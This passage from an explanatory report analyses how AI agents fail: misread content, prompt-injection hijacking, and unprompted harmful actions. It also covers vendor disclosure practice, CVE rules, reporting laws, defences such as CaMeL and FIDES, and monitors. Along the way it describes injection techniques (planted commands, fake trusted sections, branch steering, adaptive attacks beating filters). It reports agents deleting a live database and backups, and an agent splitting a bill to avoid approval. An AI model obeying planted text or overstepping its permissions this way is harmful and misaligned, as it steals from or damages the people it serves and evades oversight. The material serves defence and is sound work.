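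Piao and colleagues then compared the policies with 320 incidents from the AI Incident Database, all from before 2025. They write that most of the incidents concerned content safety, but in their own breakdown, discrimination, toxic content and misinformation together account for 41%. Even so, only 5% of the vendors accepted reports of such problems.

Vendors gave several reasons for excluding AI problems. Eight said the problem had no demonstrable impact, seven that the model was behaving as expected, five that nobody could reliably reproduce the problem, four that the risk was low, and two that they could not patch it. Before it opened its safety bounty, OpenAI argued that such issues are not standalone flaws that it can fix directly.

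A bounty pays for details of a flaw that the vendor can reproduce and repair, whereas an incident database collects reports of harm. A developer learns nothing new from a report that a model once got a date wrong, because it already knows that the model makes mistakes. But if the report shows that an agent misreads every invoice with a certain layout, the developer can reproduce the error. A company that reports a corrupted-output error should therefore look for a pattern first and include several examples.

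The argument that nobody can patch a wrong answer is also weaker for a company that uses a model than for one that trains it. Air Canada didn't need to retrain anything to stop its chatbot from giving wrong advice about bereavement fares. Part of the mismatch may also come from the data, because the AI Incident Database relies heavily on news coverage and, as Piao and colleagues point out, journalists may never hear about an attack that a vendor quietly fixes.

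A customer may also not know which company is responsible, because many agents run on another company's model and the seller doesn't always say which one. Piao and colleagues recommend that sellers either pass relevant reports to the model's developer or tell researchers which AI services they use. Until sellers routinely do this, a customer should report to whoever sold it the agent and ask in writing whether the seller has forwarded the report. More than a third of sellers have no reporting channel, so a customer should ask for a contact before buying.

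### When a flaw gets a CVE number

A CVE number publicly identifies a flaw, so security teams can search for it and their scanning software can warn them about it. Hundreds of organisations assign these numbers, many of them for flaws in their own products. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) have governed this process since 25 August 2026.

Under these rules, a vulnerability is a weakness that someone can exploit to damage confidentiality, integrity or availability. A misread digit gives an attacker nothing to exploit, so a corrupted-output error will rarely lead to a CVE. A control-hijacking error often could lead to one. For example, CIRCL's database includes a flaw in GitLab, a platform for software projects, that let an attacker use prompt injection to extract the contents of a private issue. Customers who ran their own copy of GitLab had to install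 a new version, and the CVE entry listed the affected versions.

Many agents run only on the vendor's servers. The vendor can repair them for everyone at once, so customers have nothing to install and may never hear of the flaw. The CVE Program's rules forbid organisations from refusing to give a flaw a CVE number solely because the product runs in the cloud or uses AI. If a product exists only as a hosted service, its entry carries a tag saying so. The program also recommends numbering and publishing a flaw if it could cause significant harm, or if anyone other than the vendor needs to act or assess the risk. A customer whose agent was open to attack for a month needs to check that month's logs, which seems to meet the second condition. The vendor keeps some discretion because this is a recommendation.

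A different rule gives vendors a reason to refuse a report. Under this rule, getting past an inherently imperfect detection method shouldn't normally count as a vulnerability unless the method is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation has a specific flaw. A vendor could reasonably argue that a filter for planted commands is such a method, but that argument doesn't cover the rest of the agent. If an attacker who gets past the filter can read another customer's files, the missing restriction on those files is a separate weakness.

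It is also debatable whether the flaw belongs to the model or to the application around it. NVIDIA argues that CVE numbers should generally go to applications and frameworks, because a model's susceptibility to adversarial input is a statistical property that developers have to design around. In October 2025 the CVE Board (2025) discussed a draft guide to assigning CVE numbers to AI flaws, including prompt injection, which also attributed most problems to applications.

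The rules contain a test that could settle the matter case by case. When products are vulnerable because of another product they use, each gets its own number if it could have used that other product securely. If no secure way exists, they all share one. For prompt injection, the test is whether a developer can build a secure agent on a model that may obey any text it reads. NVIDIA's position assumes that a developer can. Organisations that can't reach a clear decision should assign a number anyway.

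The CVE Program is also running a six-month trial for AI laboratories, the *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot*. It covers flaws that the laboratories find in other people's software, so it won't produce more entries about the laboratories' own agents.

### Flaws that vendors paid for but didn't announce

In coordinated disclosure, the person who finds a flaw reports it privately to the vendor, the vendor prepares a fix, and the two agree on a date to publish the details. The delay keeps the details from attackers while users are unprotected, but the process works only if they are eventually published.

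Three companies skipped that step after Aonan Guan, a security researcher, hijacked coding tools from Anthropic, Google and GitHub, which Microsoft owns. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* describes how he stole secret keys by putting commands in the titles and comments that the tools read. The text he planted for Google's tool included a fake "trusted content section", much like the forged supplier record in case (c). Anthropic paid him $100, GitHub paid $500, and Google paid an undisclosed amount. None issued a public advisory or a CVE number.

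Anthropic rated the flaw 9.4 out of 10 and responded by adding to the security advice in its documentation. The $100 matches what its May 2026 policy offers for reports that lead to a documentation change. Users who had already installed the tool had little reason to reread that advice. But they needed to act, because these tools run inside users' own projects and some users deliberately stay on an older version. The current CVE rules recommend assigning a number under several conditions, including when users need to act.

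The CVE Program recommends assigning a number whether or not a fix exists, and a warning would have let users restrict what the tools could access. Both points hold even if, as the vendors could argue, no version is completely safe because models can't reliably distinguish data from commands. Cline failed earlier in the process, when it didn't act on Khan's private report.

A company that has suffered an incident should read a vendor's bounty terms before reporting through the bounty. Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish, but asks them to tell nobody else about a flaw until it gives written permission. It promises to acknowledge a report within three business days but sets no deadline for giving permission, and a victim may need to warn its suppliers or a regulator before then. Vendors' terms can't block a CVE request indefinitely. Since August 2026, an organisation that assigns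 CVE numbers has had to offer a way to request one without such restrictions. If it doesn't, it loses the right to decide on the request first, and the requester can ask another organisation.

There is much less reason to keep a corrupted-output error secret. Reporting that an agent misreads a certain invoice layout gives attackers little, and the longer the company waits, the more people may rely on wrong figures. If an attacker planted text in a document, the company can warn others early about the kind of document involved and share the exact wording only with the vendor.

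### Duties set by law

Vendors choose which reports to accept, but several laws require reporting. Four of these laws cover much of what an agent might do in Europe or California.

| Law | Who reports, and to whom | What triggers the duty | Deadlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Cyber Resilience Act, Article 14 | Manufacturer, to a national incident response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency | An actively exploited vulnerability, or a severe incident affecting the product's security | Early warning in 24 hours and a fuller notice in 72; final report 14 days after a fix is available for a vulnerability, or one month after the fuller notice for an incident |
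| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Articles 33 and 34 | The organisation that decides how to use the data, to its data protection authority and sometimes to the people affected | A breach of security affecting personal data | 72 hours for the authority; "without undue delay" for people at high risk |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Provider of a high-risk AI system, to the national market surveillance authority | A serious incident | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
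| California's SB 53 | Developer of a frontier model, to the state's Office of Emergency Services | A critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if death or serious injury is imminent |

The Cyber Resilience Act comes closest to drawing the distinction between the two classes. Its reporting duties have applied since 11 September 2026, including to products already on the market. It counts a vulnerability as "actively exploited" if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it in a system without the owner's permission. Of cases (a) and (b), only (b) could qualify. A researcher's demonstration doesn't qualify, so the difference between realised harm and demonstrated capability has legal consequences.

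This first trigger therefore depends on an attacker. The second, a severe incident, covers events that impair a product's ability to protect important data or functions, so an accident might qualify. Both duties fall on the manufacturer, and the company that lost £8,400 would have nothing to file. But its complaint may make the manufacturer aware of the attack and start the 24 hours. The Act covers software products and the remote services they need to work, but it may not cover a service that people use only through a website.

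Under the GDPR, the cause matters much less. A personal data breach is a breach of security that leads to the accidental or unlawful destruction, loss, alteration or disclosure of personal data, or to unauthorised access to it. A breach can be accidental, so it doesn't require an attacker. If the GDPR had applied, the deletion of records about executives in the Replit incident could have counted as a breach. So could Meta employees' brief access to user data, although the agent involved had only given bad advice. An organisation need not notify the supervisory authority if a breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk, but it must keep a record of every breach.

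The misdirected Harrow Paper payment probably involved no personal data, since the account belongs to a company. But in case (b), the same command could have made the agent read or forward employees' emails, and the company must find out whether it did. If another firm runs the agent on the company's behalf, that firm must tell the company about a breach without undue delay. The UK's version of the GDPR has the same 72-hour limit. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the EU limit to 96 hours and requiring companies to notify authorities only of high-risk breaches, so companies should check which rule is in force.

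The duty to report under Article 73 of the AI Act depends on the harm and the kind of system. A serious incident is one that leads, directly or indirectly, to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment, whether or not an attacker was involved. The system must also be high-risk, a category that includes AI used to select job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. An agent that only pays invoices is unlikely to be high-risk.

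An EU amendment in force since 27 July 2026 also postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Because Article 73 depends on the high-risk category, it will probably have little practical effect before those dates. Article 55 already requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay.

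SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026 and is narrower still. It concerns developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and it defines four kinds of critical safety incident:

* unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their modification or theft, that results in death or bodily injury
* harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning roughly one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident
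* loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
* a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The first kind usually involves an attacker, the fourth requires no harm, and the other two depend mainly on the harm. The false tip to the Philadelphia police came from a frontier developer's model, but it injured nobody and doesn't resemble any of the four. It doesn't seem to trigger any of the three European laws either. The law may therefore designate nobody to receive a report of an unprompted harmful action that falls short of a catastrophe, unless the action affects personal data or a product's security, and the public learns about it only if the developer chooses to publish.

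### Reporting before the cause is known

Only the exploited-vulnerability rule in the Cyber Resilience Act depends directly on whether there was an attacker, and it has the shortest deadline, 24 hours. A replay test with enough runs, or a vendor's reply about which model version was running, could easily take longer. So the company has to decide what to send before it knows whether the error was a corrupted output or a control hijacking.

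The GDPR lets an organisation provide information in stages, and the AI Act lets a provider send an incomplete first report. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, considers an organisation aware of a breach once it is reasonably certain that a security incident has compromised personal data. That leaves time for a brief investigation but not a complete one. The organisation needs to know what happened to the data, which is often clear from the tool calls, and it can add the cause later.

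Until the company knows whether the error was corrupted output or a hijack, it should send the case to the vendor's security team as a possible hijack. Ruling out a misread digit takes the team an hour, while a real attack filed as feedback about content may leave the attacker weeks to repeat it. The report should keep to what the evidence shows. On the first day, it is accurate to write "The agent paid an account that is not on file, and we are examining the invoice." "We were hacked" may not be accurate, and customers, insurers and the police could all act on it. The company should also record when it learned each fact, because it may later have to show when a deadline began.

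The row on personal data can apply together with any of the others.

| What the evidence shows | Tell first | Who else may need to know | What to send |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong content, no planted text | Everyone who relied on it; the bank if money moved | The vendor, through its feedback channel | The input, the output, the model version and other examples of the error |
| A planted command or planted fact caused the action | The vendor's security team; the bank if money moved | The apparent sender of the document, the police, and authorities if the company makes the agent | The original document, the logs and the replay results |
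| A harmful action with no planted text | Whoever the action affected | The vendor's safety team, or its security team if it has none | The agent's instructions and permissions, and the full run |
| Planted text that the agent ignored | The vendor's security team | The apparent sender, or the owner of the web page | The text, where it was, and which model read it |
| Personal data exposed, altered or lost, whatever the cause | The data protection authority, within 72 hours unless a risk to people is unlikely | The people affected, if the risk to them is high | What the company knows so far, with the rest to follow |
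| Class not yet known | The vendor's security team; the bank if money moved | Any authority whose deadline may already be running | The action and its effects, with the cause marked "under investigation" |

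## Preventing a recurrence

Reporting the Harrow Paper payment to the bank and the vendor won't stop the agent from making a similar payment. If the company knows the cause, it can fix it directly. If it doesn't know the cause, it can still restrict what the agent can do. The right fix depends heavily on the class of error, and a fix for one class can make errors of the other class more likely.

### Reducing wrong content

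*Grounding* means giving a model the relevant documents and requiring it to base each statement on a passage in them. It helps most with facts the model would otherwise have to recall, such as an airline's refund policy. The answer can still differ from the passage. Google's AI Overviews, for example, sometimes contradict the pages they cite. In case (a), the accounts agent had the genuine invoice in its context and still got a digit wrong.

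Grounding also creates a security risk, because an agent that searches the web to check a fact reads text that strangers can write. Chatbots probably repeated Germain's invented hot-dog ranking because they used live search. The company's own records are a safer source where they exist.

Ordinary software can check some values better than any model. An international bank account number (IBAN) contains two check digits. After a fixed rearrangement, a valid IBAN leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 97. Misreading one digit changes the rearranged number by *d* × 10ᵏ, where *d* is between 1 and 9. Because 97 is prime and divides neither *d* nor any power of 10, the remainder always changes, and the software rejects the number. If the company paid by IBAN, this check would catch every misreading of a single digit with very little computation. It would not stop a payment to a thief's account,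 because that account also has a valid IBAN.

Amounts and dates have no check digits, but a second program can help catch errors in them by reading the invoice separately. In the earlier constructed example of 10,000 invoices a month and a 0.2% error rate, suppose the second program is as accurate as the first. If their errors are independent, both misread the same invoice about once every two years, and a person has to resolve about 40 disagreements a month. But if half of each program's errors come from the same confusing layouts and produce the same wrong number, 10 errors a month go undetected. Two copies of one model will probably share more errors than two different programs.

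A model can also abstain. Kalai and colleagues trace guessing partly to tests that give nothing for a blank, and a developer could instead deduct *c* points for each wrong answer. If the model has probability *p* of being right, an answer is worth *p* − *c*(1 − *p*) points on average and a blank is worth zero. Answering therefore pays only if

*p* > *c*/(1 + *c*).

With a nine-point penalty, the model should answer only when it is more than 90% sure.

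The company faces a similar choice. If a wrong payment costs €1,500 on average and asking an employee costs €6, the agent should ask whenever the chance of an error exceeds 0.4%. It should process an ordinary invoice, which has a 0.2% chance of error, without asking, but it should ask about a blurred scan with a 5% chance. The rule works only if the model's confidence matches its accuracy, because an agent that is wrongly 99.9% sure of a blurred digit won't ask about it.

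Human review is the most expensive of these measures. Checking 10,000 invoices a month at two minutes each takes 333 hours, which costs €10,000 at €30 an hour. Catching 90% of the 20 errors would save €27,000, so the review is worthwhile if nothing else checks the payments. If independent software has already caught nearly all the errors, the review still costs €10,000 but saves almost nothing. Running the automatic checks first and having people review only the disagreements makes more sense. Reviewers also need a clear definition of an error, because the standard they apply can greatly change how many they report.

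### Fixing the plan before the agent reads the invoice

Checks on content don't stop planted text from controlling the agent's actions. CaMeL, introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025), addresses this by fixing the actions before any outside text arrives. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) explains the design, which would handle the Harrow Paper request roughly as follows.

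1. A *privileged* model receives the employee's request and the tool descriptions, but nothing from the mailbox. It writes a short program that finds the invoice, extracts the amount, looks up the account in the supplier file, asks a person if the amount is above the limit, and pays.
2. Ordinary software runs the program. When the search returns the invoice, the software stores the text in a variable whose contents the privileged model never sees.
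3. To extract the amount, the program passes the variable to a *quarantined* model, which can read the invoice but has no tools.
4. The software records where each value came from and who may receive it. The amount came from an outside document, and the account number came from the supplier file.
5. Before each tool call, the software checks these records against a policy, such as "account numbers must come from the supplier file".

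A hidden command to forward the mailbox achieves nothing here, because the only model that reads it can't send email and the program has no step that forwards anything. Outside data can affect which of the plan's existing branches runs, but it can't add an action. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this property control-flow integrity.

The policy in step 5 protects the values. Without it, the privileged model might write a program that takes the account number from the invoice, and the quarantined model could return the thief's number. Choi and colleagues found that CaMeL without policies let through 25.0% of data injections, and that only its strictest mode stopped them all.

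### Labelling data by its source

Costa and colleagues at Microsoft built a more flexible system, FIDES, which lets the model keep planning as results arrive. Each piece of data carries a label for integrity (trusted or untrusted) and a label for confidentiality (who may read it). When two pieces are combined, the result inherits the restrictions of both. If Ana, Ben and Carla may read one document, and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both. If either document is untrusted, so is the summary.

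The same rule applies to the model's context. Once an untrusted sentence enters it, the software treats everything the model produces afterward as untrusted. The policy then blocks consequential actions such as payments, so an agent that had read an invoice could never pay it.

FIDES avoids this by hiding untrusted text in variables, as CaMeL does, but only when the text would lower the context's label. The planning model can send an isolated model a question about a variable and restrict the form of the answer. A yes-or-no answer carries one bit, which is too little to hold a command, so a policy can let the planning model read it and act on it.

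Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, now an old model. Without policy checks, 152 injections succeeded against an ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES. With the checks on, none succeeded against either agent. The table shows the share of ordinary tasks each agent completed when not under attack.

| Tasks | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent, with checks | FIDES, with checks |
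|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack messages | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

The policy checks provide the security, and hiding text in variables lets the agent do some of the work that the checks would otherwise block. Travel is the exception, because the policy allows many travel tools even after the agent has read untrusted text. GPT-4o also had trouble using the variables. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks.

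Many of the banking failures were intentional. In those tasks, the user asks the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policy forbids, so no improvement in the model will make the tasks compatible with the policy.

### What CaMeL costs

Several groups have rerun CaMeL on AgentDojo. In *SecureClaw* (2026), none of 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. In *AgentSys* (2026), CaMeL with GPT-4o-mini stopped every attack and completed 30% of ordinary tasks, compared with 64% for an undefended agent. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences against attacks that adapt to the defence. CaMeL was the most effective overall, but it also reduced ordinary work the most on four of the five models.

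Peters-Gill and colleagues, by contrast, describe CaMeL's performance loss as comparatively modest. The reruns in *SecureClaw* and *AgentSys* may exaggerate the loss, since both papers present competing systems and GPT-4o-mini is a weak model for writing programs. Peters-Gill and colleagues also found that the loss from their own extension of CaMeL tended to shrink as models improved. I would not assume a fixed loss of 30%, but a company should measure the loss on its own tasks before adopting such a design.

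Part of the drop in completed tasks comes from the policies. In *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), CaMeL completed 18 of 48 banking runs with its policy checks turned on. The paper's own agent, Randori, completed roughly twice as many with its checks always on. Randori allows *endorsement*, an explicit rule for treating an untrusted value as trusted. The accounts agent could endorse an account number from an invoice if it matches the supplier file, and that comparison would also catch a misread digit.

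### What the guarantee doesn't cover

These designs restrict actions, so they can't guarantee that what an agent writes is true. Costa and colleagues give the example of an agent that summarises three emails and sends the summary to a colleague. One email contains an instruction to write an empty summary, and the isolated model follows it. The agent then sends the empty summary to the right person, so it takes no forbidden action.

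A false source can cause the same problem even if every model works perfectly. If a supplier emails that a shipment has arrived when it hasn't, an accurate summary will repeat the lie, and a manager may pay for goods that never came. The company could forbid untrusted text in outgoing messages, but then the agent could no longer summarise outside email.

False data can also make a legitimate plan take a harmful branch. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) demonstrates this attack, which it calls branch steering, on agents that operate a computer through its screen. In the Harrow Paper plan, a forged amount just below the approval limit would send the program down the branch that pays without approval. Applying CaMeL's approach to these agents preserved up to 57% of the performance of larger models.

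The guarantee may also fail when one agent gives work to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL. A user asked the system to send Julie a Slack message summarizing job applicants, but the applicant database contained a planted command to email the data to an outsider. The coordinating agent did not obey the command, but it pasted the summary into its request to the agent that sends messages. That agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so it planned an extra email to the outsider.

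Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data between agents through separate channels. In their tests, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time with no protection, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. The 0.2% rate suggests that few of the benchmark's attacks exploited the gap, although the example shows that a suitable attack can.

### Agents that remember

When an agent saves information, it also needs to save the label that marks whether the information is trusted. SPA, a system by Girrens and Wang, is designed for cases like an invoice that an agent saves on Monday and pays on Tuesday. It stores the account number, labeled as untrusted, where the planning model can't read it. On Tuesday the planning model receives only a description of what the agent saved, and writes a complete plan for retrieving and using it.

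Before any tool runs, SPA follows the labels through every step and branch of the plan. If an untrusted value would reach a tool that requires trusted input, SPA rejects the plan and ends the request. It doesn't tell the planning model why, because repeated revisions could turn an unsafe plan into one that passes.

Girrens and Wang tested SPA with GPT-5.4 nano on AgentDojo and on a version they had divided into linked requests.

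| Test | Label checks | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single requests | Off | 0.4% | 53.0% |
| Single requests | On | 0.0% | 29.0% |
| Linked requests | Off | 0.3% | 62.5% |
| Linked requests | On | 0.2% | 35.3% |

AgentDojo counted two of the linked runs as successful attacks even though SPA had rejected the plan.

Planning in advance alone stopped nearly every attack. On single requests, adding label checks prevented four more of 949 attacks from succeeding, but lowered the share of ordinary work completed by 24 percentage points. Most of these attacks were planted commands, which a fixed plan already handles well, and Girrens and Wang acknowledge that the test barely covers delayed attacks through memory. A forged account number contains no command and would fit into a fixed plan, so a company that pays invoices has more reason to want the labels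 than these results suggest.

It would also lose more work to the checks. About 53% of the single-request runs ended when the checks rejected the plan, typically because it would have passed outside text as an argument to a sensitive tool. Paying an invoice requires passing text in this way. Girrens and Wang suggest limited endorsement as one way to recover the lost work.

### Models trained to resist injection

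Training a model to ignore planted commands is much easier for the company that deploys it, because the agent's design doesn't have to change. It also works better than it used to. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports OpenAI's August 2026 figures, in which indirect injections succeeded in 2.94% to 3.77% of attempts, depending on the version of GPT-5.6. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), GPT-6 Astra, released a month later, is significantly more robust than GPT-5.6 Sol.

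These rates depend on how good the attacker is. Less than 1% of the attacks collected in a public competition between human attackers succeed against recent Gemini models. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) used teams of AI agents that shared notes as they searched for attacks. Even the most robust models tested followed some of the planted commands, and every model resisted significantly less often when the attackers were more capable.

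Google's safeguards outside the model were off in those tests, so a finished product should resist planted commands better. The commands also asked for harmless actions unrelated to the user's task. Kurakin and colleagues chose these to test whether a model follows outside text at all, since a model may refuse a harmful command only because it detects the harm. A thief's request for a payment might therefore succeed less often than the test commands did. But a routine payment doesn't look harmful, so a model that relies on detecting harm could fail to refuse it.

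Earlier defences also failed once attackers adapted. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) examined two defences that rely on wording. One marks the trusted text in the prompt, and the other repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. Ma and colleagues tested PIGuard, a filter that had blocked every fixed attack, and used six rounds of automatic rewriting to raise the attack success rate to 28.0% on GPT-4o-mini. A vendor's claim that its filter stops all known attacks is therefore weak evidence that it will stop new ones.

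Ma and colleagues also found that the user's wording affects how often attacks succeed. With PIGuard in place, 17.3% of attacks succeeded when the request specified the action and all its details, compared with 54.2% when the user left the choice of action to the document. For example, "Pay Harrow Paper £8,400 at the account on file" is safer than "Deal with this invoice" and only a few words longer.

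Simon Willison, a software developer who proposed the two-model idea behind CaMeL, describes a public challenge to make an agent built on Claude Opus 4.6 leak a secret by email. Nobody succeeded in 6,000 attempts, but he still advises against using an agent where an injection could do irreversible damage. That seems right to me, because a low success rate doesn't limit how much damage one successful attack can do.

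### When the fix doesn't match the error

Suppose the company mistakes the hidden command in case (b) for a hallucination and installs software that compares each payment with the invoice. The software would have stopped this payment, because the visible account number on the invoice is correct. But the next hidden command might tell the agent to forward the mailbox, and checking for false information wouldn't catch that because every forwarded email would be genuine. And if a thief alters the number in the invoice's payment box, as in case (d), a payment to the thief would match the invoice.

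The company could just as easily make the opposite mistake, taking the misread digit in case (a) for an attack and responding only by separating planning from reading. If the quarantined model then returns the wrong number from a genuine invoice, the program still pays it. Kim and colleagues say explicitly that their defence does not address hallucination, which they leave to other methods. The company would lose much of the agent's usefulness without fixing the error.

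The effect recorded in the grid, meaning what the attack changed, is a better guide to the fix than the label "hijacking", even when that label is correct. Russinovich's defence worked mainly against attacks that made an agent call the attacker's tool. In his tests, only further training of the model removed attacks that changed an argument in a legitimate call. When the user had told the agent to follow a document, the fix was to track where the data came from.

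The table applies several fixes to four of the accounts agent's possible failures.

| Fix | Misread digit | Altered number on the invoice | Command to forward the mailbox | Bill split to avoid approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second reading of the invoice | Usually works | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Plan fixed before reading | No effect | No effect | Works | May work |
| Account must match supplier file | Works | Works | No effect | No effect |
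| No permission to email outsiders | No effect | No effect | Works | No effect |
| Approval limit applied to each supplier's daily total | Limits the loss | Limits the loss | No effect | Works |

### Controls that don't depend on the cause

The last three fixes in the table limit what the agent can do, regardless of why it acts, and software outside the model enforces them. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues for this approach in general. It treats the model as an untrusted component and shows how limits in the surrounding system could have prevented eleven real attacks.

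Some experimental evidence supports putting the limits outside the model. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine defences with more than 20,000 attacks designed to extract secrets. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A filter written in ordinary code, which checked each response before the user saw it, leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. Code can recognise an exact secret or an account number that isn't on file, but it can't reliably recognise a misleading summary.

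*Least privilege* means giving an agent only the permissions its job requires. The accounts agent needs to read invoices and pay suppliers on file, but not to read the rest of the mailbox or add suppliers. Kim and colleagues go further and split the agent in two, giving the part that reads untrusted data fewer permissions than the part that doesn't. At PocketOS, a single call deleted both the database and its backups. A separate credential for the backups would have prevented that call from deleting both.

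*Reversible actions* give the company time to notice an error. The payment tool could hold the first payment to any new account for a day, and a delete command could move files to a recoverable folder for a month. The drawbacks are a short delay and some extra storage. A disclosure can't be reversed once someone outside the company has read the data, so sending data out needs tighter permissions than deleting it.

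*Spending limits* should apply to totals as well as to single payments. In the hypothetical hijack described earlier, a thief could take €2 million through 40 payments of €50,000. If the tool allowed no more than €50,000 a day to any one recipient, and someone reviewed the payments daily, a thief with one account could take only €50,000. A thief with ten accounts could still take €500,000, so it makes sense to combine the limit with the supplier file.

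*Confirmation outside the model* means ordinary software asks a person to approve an action and shows the actual recipient, account number and amount from the tool call. It shouldn't show the model's description, which may contain the same error or come from the attacker. Human approval has proved unreliable in red-team exercises, where people play the attacker to test a system. Costa and colleagues warn that frequent requests cause confirmation fatigue and give attackers a chance to deceive the approver. The company should request approval only for actions it can't reverse and payments to accounts it has never paid before.

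### Harm with no false fact and no planted text

The agent that splits a bill to avoid asking for approval has read every number correctly and followed no outsider's instructions. A fact-checker would pass both payments, and a filter for planted commands would find nothing. Labels don't help either, because a policy that blocks untrusted data will allow a bad decision based on trusted data. Costa and colleagues saw a mild version of this when a user asked an agent to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. The agent judged a payment suspicious because it was large, without reading its description, and changed the password without breaking any policy.

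Girrens and Wang likewise exclude alignment failures that don't involve the flow of information, but a fixed plan could prevent some of them as a side effect. A model that has to write the plan before it sees the amount can't react to a large bill by splitting it, although it could still write a plan that splits any bill above the limit. The same restriction would be hard to impose on a coding agent like Replit's, whose work is largely reacting to unexpected results. For that agent, a credential that couldn't change the live database during the freeze would have been enough.

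Training can make such actions rarer. OpenAI reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. It also found that the newer model was significantly less likely to lose data, make unauthorised transactions or get around controls. However, OpenAI ran these tests on its own models, and a lower rate of such actions doesn't reduce the damage that any one of them does.

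A scheme with only two classes would therefore lead the company to buy the wrong fix. It would buy better fact-checking if an analyst filed the split bill under corrupted output, or a filter if the analyst filed it under hijacking. The scheme needs a third class for unprompted harmful actions, or at least a separate entry for the permission that made the harm possible. An investigator can often fill in that entry before anyone knows the cause. For the split bill, the investigator would write that the payment tool compared each payment with the approval limit but never added the payments up.

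## Detecting each kind in running systems

The fixes in the previous section won't stop every error, so the company also needs a monitor, a program that watches the agent's runs and flags anything that looks wrong. A monitor can read the text entering the agent's context, the agent's tool calls with their arguments, and its answers.

In case (a) of the Harrow Paper example, where a digit is misread, the run looks almost exactly like a correct one. To find the error, the monitor has to compare the account number with something else, such as the supplier file or a second reading of the invoice. Otherwise the company doesn't find out until the supplier complains.

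A hijack can leave a trace in the agent's behaviour. When an agent is paying a bill, a hidden command to forward the mailbox makes it call an email tool, which the task doesn't require. A command that changes only the account number is harder to detect, because the resulting payment to an unfamiliar account soon after the agent read outside text looks the same as a payment to an honest new supplier.

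### Checking claims against a source

A claim checker decides whether a source document supports a statement. In *GauntletScore*, Hobbs and Hinson (2026) tested their company's checker on 29,320 claims that people had already labelled. Its balanced accuracy was 79.5%, level with the best published checker. Balanced accuracy averages the share of supported claims a checker accepts and the share of unsupported claims it rejects, so guessing scores 50%.

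The average hides a weakness in catching unsupported claims. Two of the three models in the checker, tested alone, each accepted about 89% of supported claims but caught only about 67% of unsupported ones. Results also varied by type of document, from 60% on one collection of claims to 91% on another, so a company should test a checker on its own documents before relying on it.

Errors in agent runs are harder to find than errors in text. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (Qiu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on factual passages and real agent runs with inserted errors, including cases where an agent calls the right tool but misreads the result. The best of 14 models reached about 84% accuracy on passages about real people, places and events, but the best score on agent runs was 72% in English and 65% in Chinese. A model that always answered "uncertain" would have scored 50%. Newer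 models may do better.

Someone still has to check whether the alarms are correct. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) reports an audit in which only 45% to 51% of the claims a checker flagged were true hallucinations. The rest were the checker's own mistakes, differences between sources, or mismatched document versions.

A checker also needs the right source. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8 on the same 63 claims under three conditions. The model judged 87% correctly with the right evidence, 81% with no evidence, and 38% with evidence from a simple word-matching search. The gap was much smaller on a second set of claims, but the model still did worse with retrieved evidence than with none.

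### Asking the model again

If no source is available, a monitor can ask the model the same question several times and treat disagreement as a warning. One measure, semantic entropy, groups answers that mean the same thing and calculates

*H* = −∑ *p* ln *p*,

where *p* is the share of answers in each group. If nine of ten readings of an invoice give an account ending in 4471 and one gives 4477, *H* is about 0.33. If all ten agree, it is zero.

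This works for random slips, because a second reading rarely repeats them. But if the invoice's layout causes the error, all ten readings may give the same wrong number. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) found that a small Llama model gave identical answers in all ten runs for about 12% of its hallucinations.

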